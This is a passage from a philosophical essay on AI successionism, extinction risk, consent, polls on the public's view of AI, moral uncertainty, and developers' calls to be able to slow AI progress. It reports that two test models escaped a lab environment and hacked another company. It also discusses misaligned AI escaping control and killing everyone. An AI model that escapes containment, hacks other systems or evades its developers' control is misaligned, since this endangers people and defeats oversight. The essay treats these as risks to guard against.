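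Experts disagree about whether AI could have subjective experience. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the median AI researcher gave a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100. The median member of the American public gave 30% and 60% for the same dates. These are guesses by people who mostly don't study consciousness. The psychologist Lucius Caviola surveyed 67 people with more relevant knowledge, but he says in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* that few people explicitly research the subject. He also points out that a system could have a strong capacity for experience without being especially clever. Knowing that a successor was more intelligent than us therefore wouldn't tell us whether it could feel anything.

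Even successionists have a reason to wait for better evidence about whether machines can be conscious. If we handed the world to machines that turned out to feel nothing, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Successionists would lose comparatively little by waiting, because Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety before speed applies to digital settlers too. A successionist who cares about total welfare should accept a few centuries' delay for a much better chance that the successors would be conscious.

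### What an AI system with the wrong goals would create

Even a conscious successor might not create anything worthwhile. Shiller assumed that designers would take care to make their creatures wise, loving and emotionally stable. An AI system that killed everyone would almost certainly not be what its designers wanted. His argument therefore supports replacement only once designers can control AI systems' goals, whereas people who fear extinction by AI expect it to happen because designers lack that control.

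Alexander suggests that such a system's future might lack art, music and philosophy. Almost any goal would give it a reason to study physics, since even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could use physics to make more. Art, music and philosophy may not be useful in the same way. He would also be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly many separate individuals. Millions of copies of one model working together might resemble a nation, but they might be more like a single mind.

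Happiness raises a similar difficulty. An AI system that valued happy lives would create them, but one with other goals would do so only if that served those goals. It might find that unconscious or frightened machines worked better. Barnett could reply that AI systems learn from human writing and that companies train them to be helpful, so their goals are unlikely to be completely alien. This is a reasonable hope, but the more closely an AI system shared our concerns, the less likely it would be to kill us, so a system that had killed everyone would be less likely than most to value what we do.

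Barnett's point about uncertainty also looks weaker here. We don't know whether an AI future would be better or worse than ours, but that doesn't make the two equally likely. If someone changes one ingredient in a good recipe, the result may be better or worse, but if they combine ingredients for some purpose other than eating, the result probably won't be edible. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI systems have an even chance of being conscious and, if they are, a one-in-five chance of creating a future as good as ours. If every other outcome is worth nothing, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10% of the value of our future. On Sagan's figures, the expected long-term loss is then 450 trillion lives.

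The figure could be much higher if we supposed that a successful AI future would be ten times as good as ours, or negative if we feared that AI systems would create vast numbers of suffering minds. We know of no experiment that would show which assumption is right. Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, and then assume that the kind we are likely to get by default would be good. The modest claim may well be true, but it is no reason to expect a good outcome if an AI system escapes its developers' control next year.

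### What the public thinks

No published survey seems to have asked people directly whether they would accept replacement by AI. The nearest evidence comes from questions about which AI systems should exist. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 69% of American adults surveyed in 2023 supported a ban on sentient AI, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Successionists hope for AI that is both sentient and smarter than humans. But someone might support a ban because they feared that AI systems would suffer, so the figures don't measure only loyalty to humanity.

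Other surveys cover how people would treat conscious AI systems and how much control they want to keep. According to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), people most commonly believe that future AI could be conscious and would then deserve some moral consideration, but less than humans receive. It is unclear how much they would give up for such systems. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported that 86% of 1,007 likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. An off switch is easy to support when nobody mentions its drawbacks, but people who were ready to let AI take over the world would presumably not want one.

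## Whether anyone may take the risk for everyone else

A surgeon who operates on a man after he has refused does him wrong, even if the operation succeeds and adds ten years to his life. Some critics of AI development make a similar complaint. Even if the gamble were a good bet for everybody, a few thousand developers would be making it with the lives of eight billion people who never agreed. The complaint runs like this:

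1. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to a serious risk of death without their consent.
2. Developing superintelligence at a substantial risk of extinction would expose everyone to such a risk.
3. Almost nobody has consented.
4. So developers who go ahead violate almost everyone's rights.

This is a deontological argument, based on the view that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to the best results. Showing that people would live longer on average therefore doesn't answer it.

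### Decker's charge of hypocrisy

Decker thinks a deontologist would struggle to oppose advanced AI without hypocrisy. Developing it only makes deaths possible, he argues, and so do many things we do every day. A driver may run somebody over on the way to work. A friend who stops to talk may pass on the flu. Someone who plays outside might even catch a disease that wipes out humanity. Since nobody forbids these activities, Decker concludes that risking other people's deaths can't be "the end of the argument". If critics answer that the risk from AI is much larger, he replies that anyone who argues about numbers has already accepted consequentialism, the view that only results matter.

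He is right that nobody can have a right against every risk, because ordinary life would then be impossible. Even the libertarian Cato Institute, which takes rights very seriously, concedes in a discussion of vaccine mandates that rights theory is difficult to apply to endangerment, and asks how much extra risk a person must accept before she is entitled to a remedy. The first premise therefore depends heavily on the word "serious", and somebody has to decide what it covers.

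Setting a numerical limit on the risk people may impose on others doesn't make anyone a consequentialist. Drink-driving laws, for example, limit the alcohol in a driver's blood. A driver over the limit can't defend himself by proving that his trip was worth more to him than the expected harm to other people, because the limit marks where their right not to be endangered begins.

### How far AI development resembles driving

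The charge of hypocrisy is fair only if building superintelligence resembles driving in the ways that make driving acceptable. The obvious difference is the number of expected deaths. America has roughly 240 million licensed drivers and about 40,000 road deaths a year, so an average driver accounts for about one six-thousandth of a death a year. At Ana and Ben's one-in-ten risk, superintelligence would cause 800 million expected deaths. If 10,000 people shared responsibility for those deaths equally, each would account for 80,000, nearly half a billion times as many as an average driver does in a year.

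The flu example has the same weakness. Prindle Institute's *Individual Rights, Collective Interests, and Vaccine Mandates* describes a version of Decker's argument from the Covid pandemic. Opponents of mandates argued that since nobody wants to ban driving despite the deaths it causes, people should decide for themselves whether to be vaccinated. The article replies that vaccination isn't a private choice, since it also affects the people you might infect. The pandemic is an awkward precedent for Decker whether or not mandates were justified, because we let people with colds go to work, but many governments shut schools and quarantined travellers once an infection was dangerous enough.

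Drivers also endanger each other to about the same degree, which the legal scholar George Fletcher thought was why ordinary drivers don't owe damages for every accident. Most of the eight billion people whom AI developers might kill pose no comparable danger to the developers. They can complain even though the developers would die too, just as passengers can complain about a drunk pilot who also risks his own life.

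Decker's comparison is stronger on benefits. People who never drive still eat food that came by lorry and may need an ambulance. Similarly, superintelligence might cure the diseases of people who had nothing to do with building it. This is probably the strongest point in his favour, though it depends on the cures reaching everyone. It also doesn't show that people must accept today's odds if better ones are available later.

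Driving is acceptable partly because states control it through tests, speed limits and compulsory insurance. States control AI companies much more loosely. In July 2026 more than a thousand of these companies' employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately set the pace of the whole field.

Insurance also means that a driver who injures a cyclist can pay for her treatment, or support her children if she dies. Money can't make up for her death, but requiring drivers to pay recognises what they owe. After extinction there would be nobody left to pay or be paid, and no court to order it. The threat of a lawsuit also couldn't make a reckless company more careful to avoid extinction, because the company would expect to be sued only for smaller accidents.

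So a person can drive to work and still object to a one-in-ten gamble on everyone's life without being a hypocrite. She would have more trouble objecting to a one-in-a-billion risk from a strictly regulated technology that benefited everyone.

### What religious authorities have allowed

Decker also claims that "religious thinkers have already allowed it". He cites the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Pope Leo XIV signed on 15 May 2026, and takes it to permit advanced AI while warning us to develop it rightly. The encyclical is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

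Even if Decker is right that the encyclical contains no ban, it doesn't follow that Leo XIV has allowed what Decker recommends. The pope chose the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* for his encyclical. In that earlier letter, Leo XIII accepted modern industry but told employers not to work people to exhaustion or put young children in factories. Nobody would read it as permission to run a factory with a one-in-ten chance of killing the whole town. Decker summarizes the new encyclical as a warning to build AI "rightly", which leaves open whether anyone may build it at a substantial risk of extinction.

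Decker's other examples support him less than they seem to. He writes that creating nuclear weapons was not immoral, only using them. But in Hiroshima in 2019 Pope Francis called even possessing them immoral. Decker also mentions Jewish stories in which rabbis make a golem, an artificial man, and no one condemns them. But in the Talmud's version, one rabbi makes the man and another simply tells it to return to dust. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could do the same to it. Decker himself adds that Judaism may treat the risk of extinction more strictly than any other religion.

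As far as he knows, no religious authority has explicitly called for a halt to the creation of advanced AI. That may be true of those who speak officially for a faith, but in October 2025 Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had advised the Vatican on AI, signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The argument from consent doesn't depend on a religious premise, so religious leaders' silence wouldn't weaken it.

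### Complaints before and after the event

If some risks are acceptable without everyone's consent, we need a way to tell which. One option is to ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permitted the risk, which is the contractualist test Finneron-Burns applied to voluntary extinction.

Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time, and don't let many small benefits outweigh one person's terrible loss. In one of Scanlon's examples, equipment has fallen on a technician at a television station and is giving him painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is as serious as his.

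Risk makes this harder, because nobody knows beforehand who will be harmed. *Ex ante* contractualists think each person's complaint depends on her prospects before anyone acts, so a one-in-a-million risk of death gives her only a tiny complaint. *Ex post* contractualists think we should consider the complaint of whoever actually dies, and that her loss is just as great even if it was unlikely beforehand.

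Suppose the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If the launch succeeds, an old man with one year left will live 21 years instead. A six-year-old with 70 years ahead of her will gain nothing, perhaps because the new medicine never reaches her country. If the launch fails, both will die immediately. If the probability of failure is *p*, the girl loses 70*p* years on average, while the old man gains 21(1 − *p*) − 1 years.

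| Risk of extinction | Girl's average loss | Old man's average gain | Judged by prospects beforehand | Judged by the complaint of someone actually killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 years | 19.8 years | Permissible | Wrong |
| 10% | 7 years | 17.9 years | Permissible | Wrong |
| 50% | 35 years | 9.5 years | Wrong | Wrong |

*Invented figures, with complaints measured in years of life.*

Judged beforehand, the launch becomes wrong at a risk of about 22%, above which the girl's expected loss is larger than the old man's expected loss from a ban. If everyone stood to gain the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, and wanted them, nobody would have a complaint beforehand even at a 50% risk. The verdict in the last column is the same in every row because a girl who dies loses 70 years whatever the odds were, while the old man loses only 20 under a ban. If he stood to lose 1,400 years, his complaint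 would be larger than hers, and this method would permit the launch too.

Both methods have awkward consequences in other cases. Judging a risk only by each person's prospects beforehand seems to permit doctors to pick one person at random for a fatal experiment, as long as the results improve everyone's chances of survival. If we judge by the complaints of actual victims instead, we seem to have to forbid air travel, since falling wreckage might kill a farmer, whose complaint would be far more serious than that of a passenger who had to take the train.

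Some contractualists therefore reduce the victim's complaint by the chance that there will be any victim at all. Road traffic is still hard to justify on this method, because somebody is almost certain to die in it. But the risk from AI is surprisingly easy to justify. In an extinction everyone dies together, so the chance that somebody dies is the same as the girl's own chance of dying, and the verdicts match those in the "beforehand" column. A method that makes traffic harder to justify than a 1% chance of killing everyone surely leaves something out. It compares one person's complaint with another's and doesn't count the eight billion people who would have the same one.

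The table also leaves out the option of waiting. If two more years of work would cut a 10% risk to 2%, the girl could reasonably reject a principle that let developers launch today. The old man would probably die during the wait, so contractualists would have to weigh his objection to the delay against her objection to launching today.

### Whether people would accept the gamble

People may not have accepted a risk that they could reasonably accept. But getting everyone's consent would be impossible, and requiring it would let one person block any risky technology. A ban would also affect people who never agreed to it. Someone with motor neurone disease could complain that it kept the only possible cure from her. A more realistic standard is how democracies decide on nuclear power stations, through laws that most people support and that protect those who live nearby.

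Decker believes that everyone now alive would trade some risk of death for immortality. If that were true, it would avoid the problem. But he recommends developing AI at a substantial risk, so he needs everyone to accept a risk that large, or at least an argument for overruling those who don't.

Many people may not even want a much longer life. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they would choose medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. 38% said yes and 56% said no, although the question mentioned no risk of death. About two-thirds thought most other people would want the treatments, which is Decker's mistake too. The survey is old, and people might answer differently if a real treatment existed and their friends were taking it. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone would risk death for a chance to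 live for ever.

More recent polls have covered the pace and control of AI. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, found that only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about conditions for building smarter-than-human AI. Gallup asked people to choose between safety rules and speed, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked whether creating AI was wrong in itself.

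| Pollster | Who and when | What they asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly; 19% at about the right pace; 16% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Should companies hold off building smarter-than-human AI until they can show it can be controlled? | 82% yes |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Should superhuman AI wait until it is proven safe? | 64% yes |
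| Gallup | US adults | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes; 9% preferred speed |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Americans, published 2026 | Is it wrong to create AI, whatever the benefits? | 49.5% disagreed |

*Questions paraphrased.*

The answers suggest that most Americans would not agree to a launch today if the risk were substantial, though many could accept superintelligence later. The Wisconsin result shows that a large group does not object in principle to creating AI. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most voters preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or leaving companies alone.

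The wording of the questions matters a good deal. Hardly anyone would say that companies should build machines they can't control, so the 82% doesn't measure how long people would wait. Gallup's question is more demanding because it mentions slower development, but it doesn't mention that this might delay cures. In a further analysis of its survey, the Future of Life Institute reports that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. More than a third must therefore have supported both. They may want a pause followed by strict rules, or they may approve of anything that sounds cautious.

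None of these pollsters asked what chance of extinction people would accept in return for a much longer life, so we can't tell from the polls whether Haggstrom or Decker is right about the average person. The respondents were also all Americans, who make up about 4% of the people at risk.

### Acting without knowing which view is right

Someone might find the case for rights plausible, but also Bostrom's case for present people and Sagan's case for future people. She can't wait until philosophers agree, so she needs a way to act while she is unsure.

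One method is to score how much better or worse each option is under each view, then multiply each score by her credence in that view, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be true. She adds up the results for each option and picks the one with the highest total. Another method is the moral parliament, which Bostrom developed with Toby Ord. She imagines a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to her credence in it, and the delegates debate, bargain and vote. Bostrom used the idea to defend his paper on superintelligence, suggesting that the person-affecting view might be one caucus in the parliament.

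The two methods can lead to opposite choices. Suppose Ana is 90% confident in a person-affecting view and 10% confident in an impersonal view that counts Sagan's 500 trillion future people. She must either launch superintelligence now, at a 10% risk of extinction, or wait ten years, which would halve the risk.

- On the person-affecting view, waiting avoids 400 million expected deaths from AI, which is 5% of eight billion. But about 620 million people die of other causes in the meantime, without the chance of a cure. If each of these deaths counts equally, launching now is better by 220 million lives.
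- On the impersonal view, waiting is better by 5% of 500 trillion, or 25 trillion lives.

If we weight each view by credence, launching gets 0.9 × 220 million, or 198 million, and waiting gets 0.1 × 25 trillion, or 2.5 trillion, so waiting wins easily. But in a parliament of 100 delegates, the person-affecting view has 90, enough to win a vote to launch.

They might not, because delegates can make deals. The ten impersonal delegates care about this vote more than any other, so they might offer to support generous spending on research into ageing in return for a two-year wait. The majority would give up little and gain something it wants.

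If Ana weighs each view by her credence in it, a view that involves huge numbers can determine the result even if she thinks it very unlikely. She would have to be more than 99.999% sure of the person-affecting view before launching came out better. Weighing by credence also assumes that both views measure value in the same unit, which is already questionable here. The comparison becomes harder once she includes the view that nobody may gamble with other people's lives, because she has no way to tell how many lives a violated right is worth. If she treats such a violation as infinitely bad, even the slightest belief in rights outweighs everything else.

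A moral parliament can include delegates who refuse to say how much benefit would justify the risk. Suppose Ana gives 45 seats to the person-affecting view, 45 to the defenders of rights and 10 to the impersonal view. The defenders of rights and the impersonal delegates can form a majority for waiting, even though their reasons differ. But the result depends on the rules, including which deals the delegates may make and who sets the agenda, and philosophers haven't settled those.

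### Developers who want to be able to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its 1,171 signatories had different reasons for agreeing to the request, but they were worried that AI systems would soon automate AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

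Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company. Sam Altman said in an interview that it might be necessary to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. OpenAI and Anthropic issued supportive statements, and Meta declined to comment.

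The request is more modest than Gold's headline suggests. The signatories want the ability to slow down if necessary, not a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Their published comments differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Joshua Achiam didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

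The signatories don't mention consent, and a company gives up much less by asking for tools than by slowing down. Some of them may also welcome rules that would bind their competitors. But the letter is a reason to doubt that the choice is between stopping AI entirely and accepting a substantial risk, as Decker presents it. Many of the people building the technology want a third option, and they explain that they can't create it alone because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unless the others do.

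That pressure explains why developers keep going, but it doesn't mean anyone has given them permission. A lorry driver who speeds because his rivals speed still endangers the people on the pavement. He and the pedestrians both have good reason to ask for a speed limit, though their interests may differ when the authorities set it.
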